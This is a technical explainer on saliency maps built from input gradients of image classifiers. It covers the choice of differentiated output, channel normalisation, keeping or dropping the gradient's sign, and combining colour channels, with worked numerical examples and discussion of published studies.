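# Computing a saliency map from input gradients: the sign, the absolute value and the colour channels

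## What the input gradient is and what it leaves undecided

A saliency map is an image with one value per pixel, meant to show which parts of a picture matter to a neural network's output. People who build or audit image classifiers use these maps to check, for example, whether a network that labels a photograph "gazelle" responds to the animal or to the grass behind it. One of the oldest methods, which still requires little computation compared with most others, is to differentiate the network's "gazelle" score with respect to every value in the image and colour each pixel by the result. This is known as the vanilla gradient, a sensitivity map, or saliency.

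Computing the gradient is routine, but deciding how to colour the map takes more thought. A colour image has three derivatives at every pixel, one for each channel, and each can be positive or negative, while the finished map shows only one value per pixel.

### Class scores and their derivatives

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value at each pixel, or 150,528 values in all. An image classifier passes these values through layers of weighted sums and simple non-linear functions to compute one number for each class, called the class score or logit. The class with the highest score is the prediction. Most classifiers then apply the softmax function, which exponentiates every score and divides each result by their sum, so that the outputs are positive and add up to 1 like probabilities. In this report, "class score" always means the number before the softmax.

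The score S for a chosen class has a partial derivative with respect to each of the 150,528 input values. Each derivative is the rate at which S changes when that value changes and all the others stay fixed. Together these derivatives form the input gradient, written w. Backpropagation computes all of them in a single backward pass. Training uses the same algorithm to find derivatives with respect to the network's weights, but here the weights stay fixed and the calculation continues back to the image.

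What the entries of w mean follows from the first-order Taylor expansion. Close to the image at hand, I₀, the score behaves almost like a linear function:

S(I) ≈ wᵀI + b

The term wᵀI is shorthand for multiplying every image value by its own derivative and adding up the products. The constant b makes the two sides agree at I₀, so b = S(I₀) − wᵀI₀. Substituting that gives a form that is easier to read:

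S(I) − S(I₀) ≈ wᵀ(I − I₀)

The change in the score is roughly the sum, over all input values, of each value's derivative times its change. Suppose the values run from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright), and the red value of some pixel has a derivative of +0.6. Brightening the red by 0.1 raises the score by about 0.06. If the derivative is −0.6, the same brightening lowers the score by about 0.06, and darkening the red by 0.1 raises it by that much.

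This reading is older than its use on deep networks. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) proposed the gradient of a classifier's predicted probability as an explanation of a single prediction. The sign of each entry indicates whether the prediction rises or falls when the feature increases, and the absolute value indicates how strongly. They used both. In a test on measurements of iris flowers, the explanations showed that *Iris setosa* differs from *Iris versicolor* by having smaller petals, and *Iris virginica* by having larger ones. Absolute values alone would have shown that petal size matters, but not in which direction.

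### How far the linear approximation reaches

The input gradient describes how the output responds to small changes around one image, but a large change can have quite a different effect. In the textbook chapter *Saliency Maps*, Christoph Molnar illustrates this with an output that equals the sum of two inputs until the sum reaches 1 and then stays at 1. When both inputs are 1, both derivatives are 0, since a small change to either leaves the output at 1. Yet setting both inputs to 0 would lower the output to 0. Because of this effect, called saturation, a derivative near zero is weak evidence that a pixel is unimportant. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics of attribution methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) count saturation among the formal shortcomings of saliency maps, since a feature can change the prediction substantially and still receive almost no saliency.

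The derivatives can also change a great deal between nearly identical images. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) moved one image in small steps towards a copy with faint random noise (standard deviation 0.01). A person could not tell the first image from the last, and the network classified every image along the way correctly. The red, green and blue derivatives of the pixel they tracked still changed markedly, even relative to the largest entry in the whole gradient. One example doesn't show how common this is, but the sign and size of a single derivative may depend more on the exact pixel values than on anything a viewer would recognise in the image.

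In a gradient map, a pixel "matters" only in the sense that altering it slightly would change the score.

### The first maps from a deep network

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, brought the idea to large image classifiers, and most later work traces its definition of the vanilla gradient to them. Their network had learned 1,000 classes from the 1.2 million training images of ILSVRC-2013, the 2013 edition of the ImageNet recognition challenge. They wanted to rank the pixels of an image by their influence on a class score. For a grey-scale image, which has one derivative per pixel, they took its absolute value. For a colour image they took the largest of the three absolute values:

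M(i, j) = max over k of |w(i, j, k)|

Here i and j are the row and column of the pixel, and k runs over red, green and blue. Each published map is the average of M over ten cropped and mirrored versions of the image.

They offered two reasons for using the magnitude. One starts from a classifier that is linear everywhere, S(I) = wᵀI + b. They argued that the size of a weight in this model defines the importance of the corresponding pixel, and that a deep network is approximately linear near any given image. The argument works if importance means sensitivity, but it is less convincing if importance means contribution to the score, because a weight of 0.9 on an input value of 0 contributes nothing. Smilkov and colleagues likewise say that in a linear system it is natural to call the product of weight and value the contribution.

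The better reason for dropping the sign is that the magnitude of the derivative indicates which pixels need the least change to affect the score the most. To move the score by 0.09 through a single input value, a derivative of 0.9 requires a change of 0.1, while a derivative of 0.5 requires 0.18. The sign determines whether the value must go up or down, but doesn't affect the size of the change. Anyone who wants to know where the score is most sensitive, regardless of direction, can therefore drop the sign.

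Neither reason justifies taking the maximum over channels. Both concern individual entries of w, and a pixel corresponds to a single entry only when the image is grey-scale. A pixel in a colour image can change in three channels at once, so "the least change" has no definite meaning until someone chooses how to measure the size of such a change. Simonyan and colleagues state that they took the maximum but don't explain why.

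Their quantitative evidence came from the challenge's localisation task, which asks for a box around the object as well as its class and allows five guesses per image. The network had seen only class labels in training, never boxes, so the boxes had to come from the saliency maps. The procedure had several steps:

1. Take the pixels in the top 5% of saliency as examples of the object's colours, and those in the bottom 30% as examples of the background's.
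2. Run GraphCut, a segmentation algorithm, to divide the whole image into object and background on the basis of those colours.
3. Keep the largest connected piece of the object region and draw a box around it.
4. Repeat this for each of the five classes with the highest scores.

The top-5 error on the test set was 46.4%, the share of images for which none of the five guesses was right. The winner of the challenge, whose method was not restricted to class labels, had an error of 29.9%. A fairer comparison may be the group's own entry from the year before, which learned from full annotations and had an error of 50.0% on the same data. An error of 46.4% is respectable for a method that was not trained to locate anything, and it is hard to explain unless the most salient pixels fall on the object fairly often.

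The 46.4% figure supports using gradient maps to locate objects roughly, but it doesn't show that taking the maximum absolute value across the colour channels works better than the alternatives. Simonyan and colleagues did not run the same procedure with signed derivatives, or with the three absolute values added together. The result also depends heavily on GraphCut, which they added because a saliency map may pick out only the most distinctive part of an object, and GraphCut can use colour to extend the region from there. Some of the errors have nothing to do with the maps, since the network's five best guesses missed the correct class on 17.7% of the validation images.

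### One name, several formulas

Later authors have not settled on one definition of saliency, including whether it keeps the gradient's sign. Sarpong and Commey give both the absolute derivative and the signed derivative as the definition, joined by "or". *Do Segmentation Models Understand Vascular Structure?* (2025), a study of networks that mark blood vessels in medical scans, uses the signed version and interprets positive values as pushing towards "vessel" and negative ones towards "background". Fel (2024), in *Sparks of Explainability*, describes saliency as the absolute value of the gradient, but the formula that follows omits the absolute value.

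The colour channels get even less attention. Fel mentions them in a footnote, where he describes the rule of Simonyan and colleagues as an ℓ∞ norm, the largest absolute value in a list. *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2024), a review, also gives the maximum across channels as the rule. *AGOP as Explanation* (2026), which compares several explanation methods, instead adds the three absolute values and calls the result "VanillaGrad". In his introductory course notes, *Salience Maps* (2024), Bau writes a single derivative for each pixel position and mentions neither sign nor channels.

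For a grey-scale scan the disagreement over channels disappears, because the largest of one absolute value and the sum of one absolute value are the same number. For colour photographs it does not, and two people can apply "the vanilla gradient" to the same network and the same image and come away with different maps. Three invented pixels make the problem concrete. Their derivatives, with input values again running from 0 to 1, are:

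| Pixel | Red | Green | Blue | Score change if red alone rises by 0.1 | Score change if all three rise by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0 | +0.06 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +0.05 | +0.15 |
| C | −0.9 | 0 | 0 | −0.09 | −0.09 |

At pixel A, the score responds to colour. More red or less green raises it, but brightening all the channels equally has no effect because the red and green changes cancel. At pixel B, the gradients in all the channels have the same sign, so the score changes with overall brightness. At pixel C, only red has an effect, and more red lowers the score. The maximum rule gives the three pixels values of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9, and other rules rank them differently.

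### The decisions in order

Anyone who makes a gradient map has to get from w to a picture, and each step works on what the previous one left. Once the signs are gone, for example, the red and green derivatives of pixel A can no longer cancel. The decisions come in this order:

1. Output and units. The network offers more than one number to differentiate, including the class score and the probability, and the size of every derivative depends on the scale of the input values.
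2. Sign. The map can keep positive and negative derivatives apart, drop the distinction, or become two maps. Smilkov and colleagues found "considerable ambiguity" in how to turn signed values into colours, and *A matter of attitude* (2023), which argues for separate positive and negative maps, could name only one earlier article that discussed the sign at all, and that one briefly.
3. Channels. Three derivatives have to become one value, by a maximum, a sum or some other formula.
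4. Averaging. If the map combines several gradients, from crops or from noisy copies of the image, the absolute value can come before the average or after it.
5. Display. The values still need colours, and a handful of extreme ones can leave the rest of the picture almost black.

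## Choosing the output to differentiate and the units of the input

For any class, one can differentiate at least three quantities: the class score, the softmax probability and the cross-entropy loss, which training usually minimises. Researchers use all three. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) uses the negative log-probability for consistency with its theory of training, and describes score gradients as more common in explanation research. Sometimes people don't know which quantity they are using. Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, point out that classifiers written in PyTorch usually end without a softmax, so methods designed for the probability often run on the score instead, including in popular explanation libraries such as Captum. Using the score instead of the probability can reverse the sign of a derivative.

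### From the score to the probability and the loss

Write S_k for the score of class k and p_k for its probability. The softmax probability of class c is then

p_c = exp(S_c) / Σ_k exp(S_k)

where the sum runs over all classes. A higher S_c raises p_c, and a higher score for any other class lowers it. Differentiating the fraction gives the rates:

∂p_c/∂S_c = p_c(1 − p_c), and ∂p_c/∂S_k = −p_c p_k for every other class k

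A change to one input value moves all the scores at once. The chain rule therefore multiplies each rate by the input gradient of the corresponding score, written ∇S_k, and adds up the products:

∇p_c = p_c(∇S_c − Σ_k p_k ∇S_k)

The sum on the right is the average of the score gradients of all classes, including c, weighted by their probabilities. Using the same formula for proportional changes in a feature, *ECSEL* (2026) explains that the feature makes a class more probable only when its gradient for that class exceeds this average.

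When c is the correct class, the cross-entropy loss is L = −log p_c. The derivative of log p is 1/p, so

∇L = −∇p_c / p_c = −(∇S_c − Σ_k p_k ∇S_k)

Since p_c is one number for the whole image, dividing by it rescales every pixel equally. The absolute maps of the probability and the loss are therefore identical up to scale, and look the same once each is stretched to the full brightness range. Their signed maps have opposite signs, because the loss falls as the probability rises. Anyone who back-propagates the loss, as in training, and colours positive derivatives as evidence for the class will reverse the colours. The loss also depends on the label, so if the network predicts "gazelle" for an image labelled "antelope", the loss gradient describes "antelope".

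A small test by Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, fits this algebra. They compared the probability with its logarithm in Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse map from derivatives with respect to an inner layer. In their example, the two maps were barely distinguishable. The maps did differ with RSI Grad-CAM, which combines gradients from a series of images between a baseline and the photograph. Each image has its own p_c, so the factor no longer cancels.

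The score gradient has no such simple relation to the other two, because the weighted average that separates it from them differs from one input value to the next. The table shows three invented input values in a two-class problem where the network gives class 1 a probability of 0.6 and class 2 a probability of 0.4. All derivatives in the last two columns are for class 1.

| Input value | Derivative of S₁ | Derivative of S₂ | Derivative of the probability | Derivative of the loss |
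|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | +0.5 | +0.8 | −0.072 | +0.12 |
| Y | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Z | +0.2 | −0.4 | +0.144 | −0.24 |

For X, the weighted average is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.62. Subtracting it from 0.5 leaves −0.12, and multiplying by 0.6 gives −0.072. Raising X by 0.1 confirms the sign, since it adds 0.05 to the first score and 0.08 to the second, and the probability of class 1 falls from 0.6 to about 0.593. X would therefore appear as evidence for class 1 in a signed map of the score, but as evidence against it in a signed map of the probability.

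The absolute maps also rank the inputs differently. X and Y tie for first and Z comes last if we differentiate the score, but Z comes first and Y has no effect if we differentiate the probability or the loss.

### Why the choice of output is contested

Simonyan and colleagues used the class score for their saliency maps, but the reason they gave comes from another experiment in the same paper, in which they generated an image from scratch to represent a class. An optimiser can raise the probability of "gazelle" by lowering the scores of the other classes, without making the image any more like a gazelle. Maximising the score keeps the optimisation focused on the chosen class. Simonyan and colleagues also tried maximising the probability, but the resulting images were less striking.

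That reasoning applies to a saliency map meant to show only what affects the "gazelle" score. It is much less convincing for a map meant to show why the network chose "gazelle" over "antelope", because a pixel that lowers the "antelope" score helps explain that choice.

Wang and Wang illustrate the problem with a photograph of a black-footed albatross. Their network gave the albatross a probability of 0.221 and a similar seabird, the northern fulmar, 0.731. They made a Grad-CAM map for the albatross and blurred the pixels with negative values, which should have raised the albatross's probability. It fell to 0.013 with a map based on the score but rose to 0.835 with one based on the probability. They attribute the difference to the bird's features, most of which supported both species but the fulmar more strongly.

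A rearrangement of the gradient formula makes it clear how the probability deals with shared features:

∇p_c = p_c Σ_(k≠c) p_k(∇S_c − ∇S_k)

The sum here excludes the chosen class, c. The gradient of each other class is subtracted from the gradient of c, so a region that raises both scores equally cancels out. The most probable of the other classes get the most weight. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves the equivalent result for Grad-CAM maps.

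The albatross example is a single image from the people who proposed the method. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated the work with their own code. They used photographs of birds for which the second most probable species had a probability above 0.1, and blurred everything except the regions with positive values for that species. They then measured the second species' share of the top two species' combined probability. The share was 0.288 before blurring, 0.461 after blurring with Grad-CAM maps based on the score, and 0.759 with maps based on the probability.

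Another of their experiments is closer to a plain gradient map. They took nine networks trained on ImageNet and nudged every input value up or down in small steps, to a limit of 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1, using only the sign of the derivative to choose the direction. Following the score gradient raised the score of the correct class, and following a gradient equivalent to that of the probability raised the probability and the accuracy. The steps had the same size in both cases, so the different outcomes must come from derivatives whose signs disagree. This is good evidence that sign reversals like the one at X happen in real networks, though it doesn't measure how much the absolute maps differ.

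Another weakness of the score is that the predictions don't determine it. Adding the same amount to every class score leaves all the softmax probabilities unchanged, even if the amount depends on the image. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, show that this can change the score gradients arbitrarily without changing the loss gradients. If we add to both scores a function whose derivative at X is −0.65, their derivatives become −0.15 and +0.15, so the score map for class 1 now shows X as negative. The probability derivative is still −0.072, and the network's predictions are unchanged.

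Lerma and Lucas infer that two training runs could produce networks with the same probabilities but very different score maps. Neither they nor Srinivas and Fleuret show that ordinary training does this to any great extent. Srinivas and Fleuret are puzzled that score gradients look so orderly, and suggest that the scores also capture something about what images of each class look like. If they are right, a score map may be informative, but partly about how images of a class look rather than how the network tells the classes apart.

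This dispute does not arise for a network with a single sigmoid output, which is common in two-class problems. Wang and Wang show that the score of such a network already expresses the contrast between the classes. The probability gradient is p(1 − p)∇S, and the score, probability and loss maps for the positive class have the same absolute values up to scale.

### Saturation and the evidence for the score

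The main practical objection to the probability is that its gradient nearly vanishes when the network is confident. Collecting the terms in c gives

∇p_c = p_c(1 − p_c)(∇S_c − A)

where A is the average gradient of the other classes, weighted by their probabilities. The factor in front is 0.24 when p_c is 0.6, but only about 0.001 when p_c is 0.999. The loss gradient has the factor 1 − p_c and shrinks in the same way. *GAUGE* (2026), a method for classifying examples with some types of data missing, uses the score of the predicted class for this reason.

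The objection matters less for a single map, because the same factor applies to every pixel and so cannot change their order, although rounding errors may spoil the result at extreme confidence. It matters more when comparing the strength of maps between images, or when averaging gradients from several noisy copies, since the less confident copies then dominate. Wang and Wang's weighted contrast, ∇S_c − A, drops the factor and keeps the comparison between classes. It seems to deserve wider use, because it also removes the ambiguity that Srinivas and Fleuret describe.

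Tests of the two outputs have given mixed results. In *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict a chosen class whenever an image contained a planted pattern, called a trigger, and then checked whether the maps highlighted it. For the plain gradient and two related methods, maps based on the score covered more of the trigger. Results fluctuated on a second measure, which replaces the highest-ranked pixels with clean ones and checks whether the trigger still works. Yang and colleagues then used the score for these methods. However, finding a trigger, which is a strong cue for one class, is a different problem from distinguishing two similar birds.

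They also found that the choice mattered less on datasets with more classes, which they attributed to the softmax spreading probability over more categories. According to the formula, A may be small if the gradients of many rival classes largely cancel, but a single strong rival can still make a big difference, even among 1,000 classes. The trend is weak evidence because it comes from only three datasets, which also differ in image size.

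*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports the opposite result, with the score performing worse than the probability in all nine combinations of dataset and classifier. That method adds up gradients along a path of images, and the network is presumably less sure about many of them. Lerma and Lucas make a similar distinction. They generally prefer the probability but allow that the score may work better for methods prone to vanishing gradients, and a plain gradient at one confident prediction is such a case.

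### Normalised channels and raw channels

Networks rarely receive raw pixel values. Most pipelines first subtract a mean μ from each colour channel and divide by a standard deviation σ, both computed beforehand from training images:

x̃ = (x − μ)/σ

Raising the raw value x by 0.1 raises the normalised value x̃ by 0.1/σ. The two derivatives are therefore related by

∂S/∂x = (1/σ) ∂S/∂x̃

*Differential Machine Learning* (2020) gives the same conversion, with an extra factor for networks whose output is also normalised. Software returns the derivative the user requests, which in many scripts is the one with respect to x̃, because x̃ is the network's input.

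For ordinary photographs, it hardly matters whether the derivatives are taken with respect to the normalised inputs or the pixel values. The usual ImageNet standard deviations for red, green and blue are 0.229, 0.224 and 0.225, so converting to pixel values on a scale of 0 to 1 multiplies the three derivatives by 4.37, 4.46 and 4.44. This can change which of two channels has the larger derivative only if the two are within about 2% of each other. Switching to a scale of 0 to 255 divides every derivative by 255, which doesn't change their order.

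The choice of units can matter more for satellite images, whose bands may vary by very different amounts. Suppose the blue band has a σ of 0.02 and the near-infrared band a σ of 0.2, and that at some pixel the normalised derivatives are 0.3 for blue and 0.9 for infrared. Infrared appears three times as influential as blue. Dividing each derivative by its band's σ gives 15 for blue and 4.5 for infrared, which makes blue more than three times as influential. The ranking of pixels can also change, because those with large blue derivatives gain on those with large infrared ones.

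Both versions are correct, but the raw derivative compares the effects of equal changes in recorded brightness, while the normalised derivative compares the effects of a change of one standard deviation in each band. The normalised version is probably the better default when one band barely varies, because a raw change of 0.1 would be five standard deviations in blue and half of one in infrared. Both versions have the same signs because σ is positive. Reversing the brightness scale to run from white to black would flip the signs, and changing the colour space would mix the channels.

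The conversion assumes that μ and σ are fixed. Some networks compute these statistics from each image, so changing one pixel also changes the normalisation of all the others. *ConwayNet* (2026) measures the error from ignoring this in a network for handwritten digits. Increasing the contrast of the input about its median had no effect on the normalised input, so the true derivative in that direction was 0, but holding the statistics fixed gave −9.0. In a random direction, the true derivative was −2.86 and the approximation was −1.49. Including the calculation of the statistics in the backward pass corrects the error.

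### A constant shift of the input

Subtracting the mean, unlike dividing by σ, has no effect on the gradient. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, demonstrated this with two networks that were identical except for the biases in their first layer. A unit in that layer computes wᵀx + b, where w here stands for the unit's weights. If every image shifts by a constant m, changing the bias to b − wᵀm cancels the shift:

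wᵀ(x + m) + b − wᵀm = wᵀx + b

All later layers receive the same numbers, so the predictions and the input gradient are unchanged. Kindermans and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1 for the first network and from −1 to 0 for the second. Both networks had an accuracy of 98.3%, and their gradient maps were identical. The bias has to be adjusted because the original network would treat the shifted images as different pictures, and training a second network from scratch would generally produce different weights. If a convolutional network pads the image with zeros, the padding would have to shift as well.

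Gradient × input, which multiplies each derivative by its input value, fails the same test. For a black pixel with a derivative of 0.9, the product is 0 × 0.9 = 0 in the first encoding and −1 × 0.9 = −0.9 in the second, although the pixel has the same effect on both networks' outputs. Kindermans and colleagues used a hand-drawn cat to construct a shift that would produce a misleading map of their choosing.

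## Keeping, dropping or splitting the sign

After choosing the output and the units, we have one derivative for each input value, and it may be positive, negative or zero. There are four common ways to treat its sign. If g is the derivative of the class score with respect to one input value, they are:

- Signed map: g. The map shows whether the score rises or falls when the input value rises slightly, and how fast.
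- Absolute map: |g|. The map shows how fast the score responds to a slight change, whatever the direction.
- Positive part only: max(g, 0). The map shows where a slightly higher input value would raise the score, and is blank everywhere else.
- Separate positive and negative maps: max(g, 0) in one picture and max(−g, 0) in another. The first shows where brightening would raise the score, and the second where darkening would.

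The separate positive and negative maps hold the same information as the signed map, because subtracting the negative map from the positive one gives g. Adding them gives |g|. The positive map alone holds less information, because a pixel with a value of 0 may have no effect or a large negative derivative. On a colour image, each formula applies to the red, green and blue derivatives separately, which leaves three results per pixel to combine.

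### What a negative derivative means

A negative derivative means that the class score would rise if we dimmed the pixel, as the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains. It doesn't show whether the pixel's present value helps or harms the class, so people are mistaken when they read it as evidence against the class, as they often do. *Do Segmentation Models Understand Vascular Structure?*, for example, takes it to mean that a voxel, the three-dimensional equivalent of a pixel, pushes the prediction towards "background".

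Suppose a score depends on a single pixel through S = −2x, where x runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and the pixel is dark, with x = 0.1. The score is −0.2, close to the maximum of 0 (a white pixel would give −2). The darkness of the pixel supports the class, and the derivative is negative (−2) because brightening the pixel would remove some of that support.

It is just as easy to misread a positive derivative as a sign that the pixel is currently raising the score. If S = 2x and the pixel is again at 0.1, the derivative is +2, but the pixel's low value keeps the score near its minimum.

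To find out whether a pixel's present value supports the class, we have to compare it with some other value, the baseline. Gradient × input does this by multiplying the derivative by the distance from the baseline x₀:

contribution = g × (x − x₀)

With a black baseline, x₀ = 0 and the formula reduces to the derivative times the input value, which is how the method got its name. For the dark pixel with S = −2x, the contribution is −2 × (0.1 − 0) = −0.2. With a white baseline, it is −2 × (0.1 − 1) = +1.8. Both are correct, because the score is 0.2 lower than it would be with a black pixel and 1.8 higher than with a white one. The contribution therefore changes sign when the baseline passes the pixel's own value.

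Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, call the derivative a local attribution and the contribution a global one. They illustrate the difference with a model of an investor's capital after ten years, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the sums put into two investments. The derivatives are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into the second investment. But if the investor started with $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second, most of the final capital came from the first, which contributed $105,000 compared with $10,000 from the second.

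In a linear model, gradient × input gives the exact effect of replacing an input with its baseline. In a deep network, which is not linear, it can have the wrong sign even after we have chosen a baseline. Suppose the score for a pixel x is S = 4x(1 − x), which is highest at mid-grey, and x = 0.6. The derivative is −0.8, so gradient × input with a black baseline gives −0.48. But the score is 0.96 and would be 0 if the pixel were black, so the true contribution is +0.96.

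Integrated gradients takes more computation but gets this right by averaging the derivative over the whole path from the baseline to the image before multiplying. The average here is 1.6, and 1.6 × 0.6 = 0.96. Sarpong and Commey describe gradient × input as the one-step approximation of this method with a baseline of zero.

The sign of the average depends on how much of the path it covers. In this example, the average derivative is exactly 0 over the last third of the path, from 0.4 to 0.6. It is negative over a shorter stretch and positive over a longer one. Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, prove that the sign can change in this way for integrated gradients in general, before the multiplication by the input. They note that many visualisations use a negative gradient to indicate a negative contribution, but know of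 no formal justification for this. They recommend squaring the gradient unless there is a planned use for the sign. For a single gradient, squaring ranks the input values in the same order as taking the absolute value.

An input that is unrelated to the class may also have a negative derivative. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives a minimal example with two inputs, x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d. Only s is related to the class, and d is a disturbance that affects both inputs. A model can recover s exactly by computing x₁ − x₂, whose derivative with respect to x₂ is −1. Statisticians call an input like x₂ a suppressor. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) suggests lighting and weather as possible suppressors in image classification.

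In a photograph, x₁ might be the brightness of an animal's coat, x₂ the brightness of the ground beside it, and d the strength of the sunlight. If s is 0.3 and d is 0.4, the inputs are 0.7 and 0.4. Stronger sunlight might raise them to 0.9 and 0.6, and the score would still be 0.3. The ground carries no information about the species; the model subtracts its brightness to cancel the effect of the light. The signed map makes the ground look like evidence against the class, the absolute map makes it look as important as the coat, and gradient × input with a black baseline gives it −0.4. All three accurately describe how the score depends on the ground, but no treatment of the sign can establish whether the ground is related to the class.

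The main result of the blood vessel study doesn't depend on this misreading. In 99.7% of the maps for one dataset and 94.6% for the other, the researchers found compact regions of positive derivatives close to the point whose prediction they were explaining. This shows where the network is sensitive. A negative derivative, however, doesn't show that a voxel supported "background". If a network detects a bright vessel by its contrast with the surrounding tissue, dark voxels beside the vessel will have negative derivatives and will support "vessel".

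### The case for the magnitude

Smilkov and colleagues found that whether the sign was useful depended on the dataset. They considered it useful for MNIST, where the handwritten digits are always white on black, and treated positive derivatives there as evidence for the class. On ImageNet photographs, they judged by eye that absolute values gave clearer pictures. Their explanation, which is plausible, was that many recognition tasks don't depend on colour or illumination, so the sign of the gradient varies with the context. For example, a ball would have negative derivatives if it were dark on a bright background, but positive ones if it were white on a dark background.

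A toy network illustrates the argument. Its score is the squared contrast between the ball and the ground, S = (B − G)², where B is the brightness of the ball and G is the brightness of the ground. The derivative is 2(B − G) with respect to B and −2(B − G) with respect to G. In the first photograph B is 0.2 and G is 0.8, and in the second these values are reversed. The score is 0.36 in both.

| Photograph | Region | Signed map | Absolute map | Positive map | Negative map |
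|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark ball, bright ground | Ball | −1.2 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Dark ball, bright ground | Ground | +1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| White ball, dark ground | Ball | +1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| White ball, dark ground | Ground | −1.2 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |

The network uses the same rule in both photographs, but the colours of the signed map swap. Someone who looked only at the positive part would conclude that the network recognises the white ball by the ball itself and the dark ball by the ground. The absolute map is the same for both photographs, but it gives the ball and the ground the same value, so dropping the sign removes the boundary between them.

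Gradient × input with a mid-grey baseline of 0.5 gives +0.36 in all four rows, since the brightness of each region adds to the contrast. The two contributions in a photograph add up to twice the score because the score is not linear. With a black baseline, the dark ball gets −0.24 and the white one +0.96, so the baseline has to suit the images. Smilkov and colleagues point out that a completely black ball, encoded as 0, never appears in a map made with a black baseline.

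Another argument for the magnitude is that the sign depends on an arbitrary convention. Suppose we store the same image with the brightness scale reversed, so that white is 0, black is 1 and x′ = 1 − x, and adjust the network to match. Then S = −2x becomes S = −2 + 2x′, and the derivative changes from −2 to +2, though the picture and the prediction are unchanged. Reversing the scale flips every sign in the gradient but leaves every magnitude the same. Readers therefore can't interpret a signed map unless they know which end of the scale is bright.

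Contributions stay the same after the reversal as long as we reverse the baseline too. Black is now 1, and 2 × (0.9 − 1) is again −0.2. If we instead multiply the derivative by the new input value, we get 2 × 0.9 = +1.8, which is the contribution relative to a white baseline. Code that computes "gradient times input" without mentioning a baseline still uses whatever picture 0 represents as its baseline.

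In MNIST, a higher pixel value always means more ink, but a positive derivative can still mean two things. If the pixel already has ink, that ink supports the class, at least for small changes. If the pixel is blank, adding ink would support the class. In the middle of a "0", one would expect negative derivatives, because ink there would make the digit look less like a zero. A signed map can show that the blank centre supports the class, but multiplying the gradient by the input removes this information because the input there is 0.

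### What the magnitude hides

Ancona and colleagues left saliency maps out of their comparison of attribution methods because taking the absolute value makes it impossible to tell positive evidence from negative. The dark pixel with S = −2x is a good test of this objection. Neither its absolute derivative, 2, nor its signed derivative, −2, shows whether the pixel supports the class. A reader who took the −2 as negative evidence would be roughly right if the pixel were compared with a black one, but badly wrong if it were compared with a white one.

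The absolute value hides the direction of sensitivity, and we need a baseline to turn that direction into evidence. The objection to hiding it is stronger if we want to compute contributions later. With a gradient of −2, a pixel value of 0.1 and a white baseline of 1, the correct product is −2 × (0.1 − 1) = +1.8, while the absolute value gives 2 × (0.1 − 1) = −1.8. Once the sign is gone, the contribution can't be recovered. All four gradient-based methods that Ancona and colleagues kept multiply a signed quantity by the input or by its difference from a baseline, so their comparison is about contributions and the objection makes sense within it.

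They also tested whether the signs of contributions are reliable. They repeatedly drew a hundred random sets of input values of a given size, replaced the values in each set with zeros, and compared the change in the score with the sum of the set's contributions. On several tasks the two were closely correlated for at least some set sizes. In an experiment with a handwritten digit, zeroing the pixels with negative contributions raised the score, as their signs predicted. On Inception V3, a much larger network for photographs, all the gradient-based methods were poor at predicting the sign. This test makes large changes, from the present value to 0, while a signed derivative is only guaranteed to predict the direction of small ones. Still, the sign seems least reliable for the kind of network and image where Smilkov and colleagues preferred to drop it.

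In *A matter of attitude*, Llorente and colleagues make a different, sounder objection. They argue that the absolute value no longer shows which regions would have to be brighter and which darker to improve the score. A signed derivative contains this information and needs no baseline. They also note that mixing both kinds of pixel in one picture can make the network seem unable to tell an object from its background, as happens in the absolute map of the ball.

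Four maps have been proposed to replace the absolute-value map. In their definitions, g(c, k) is the derivative of the score of class c with respect to channel k of a pixel, and c is the predicted class.

- Positive map: the largest value of max(g(c, k), 0) over the three channels.
- Negative map: the largest value of max(−g(c, k), 0) over the three channels.
- Active map: the same as the positive map, except that a channel counts only if g(c, k) is the maximum of the derivatives of all classes for that channel. Otherwise it gets 0.
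- Inactive map: the same as the negative map, except that a channel counts only if g(c, k) is the minimum of the derivatives of all classes for that channel.

These versions follow the definitions given in the text. The published formulas for the last two maps use argmax and argmin, which return a class, instead of the maximum and minimum derivative that the text describes. An implementation of the inactive map should also take the absolute value of the negative derivatives before combining the channels, as above. The published formula leaves them negative, so a zero in any other channel would be selected as the maximum.

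The active and inactive maps of a class score also take the other classes into account. In the earlier two-class example, input X had a derivative of +0.5 for class 1 and +0.8 for class 2. If class 1 is the prediction, the positive map gives X a value of 0.5, but the active map gives it 0 because brightening X would raise the score for class 2 more than the score for class 1. Input Z, with derivatives of +0.2 and −0.4, has a value of 0.2 in both maps.

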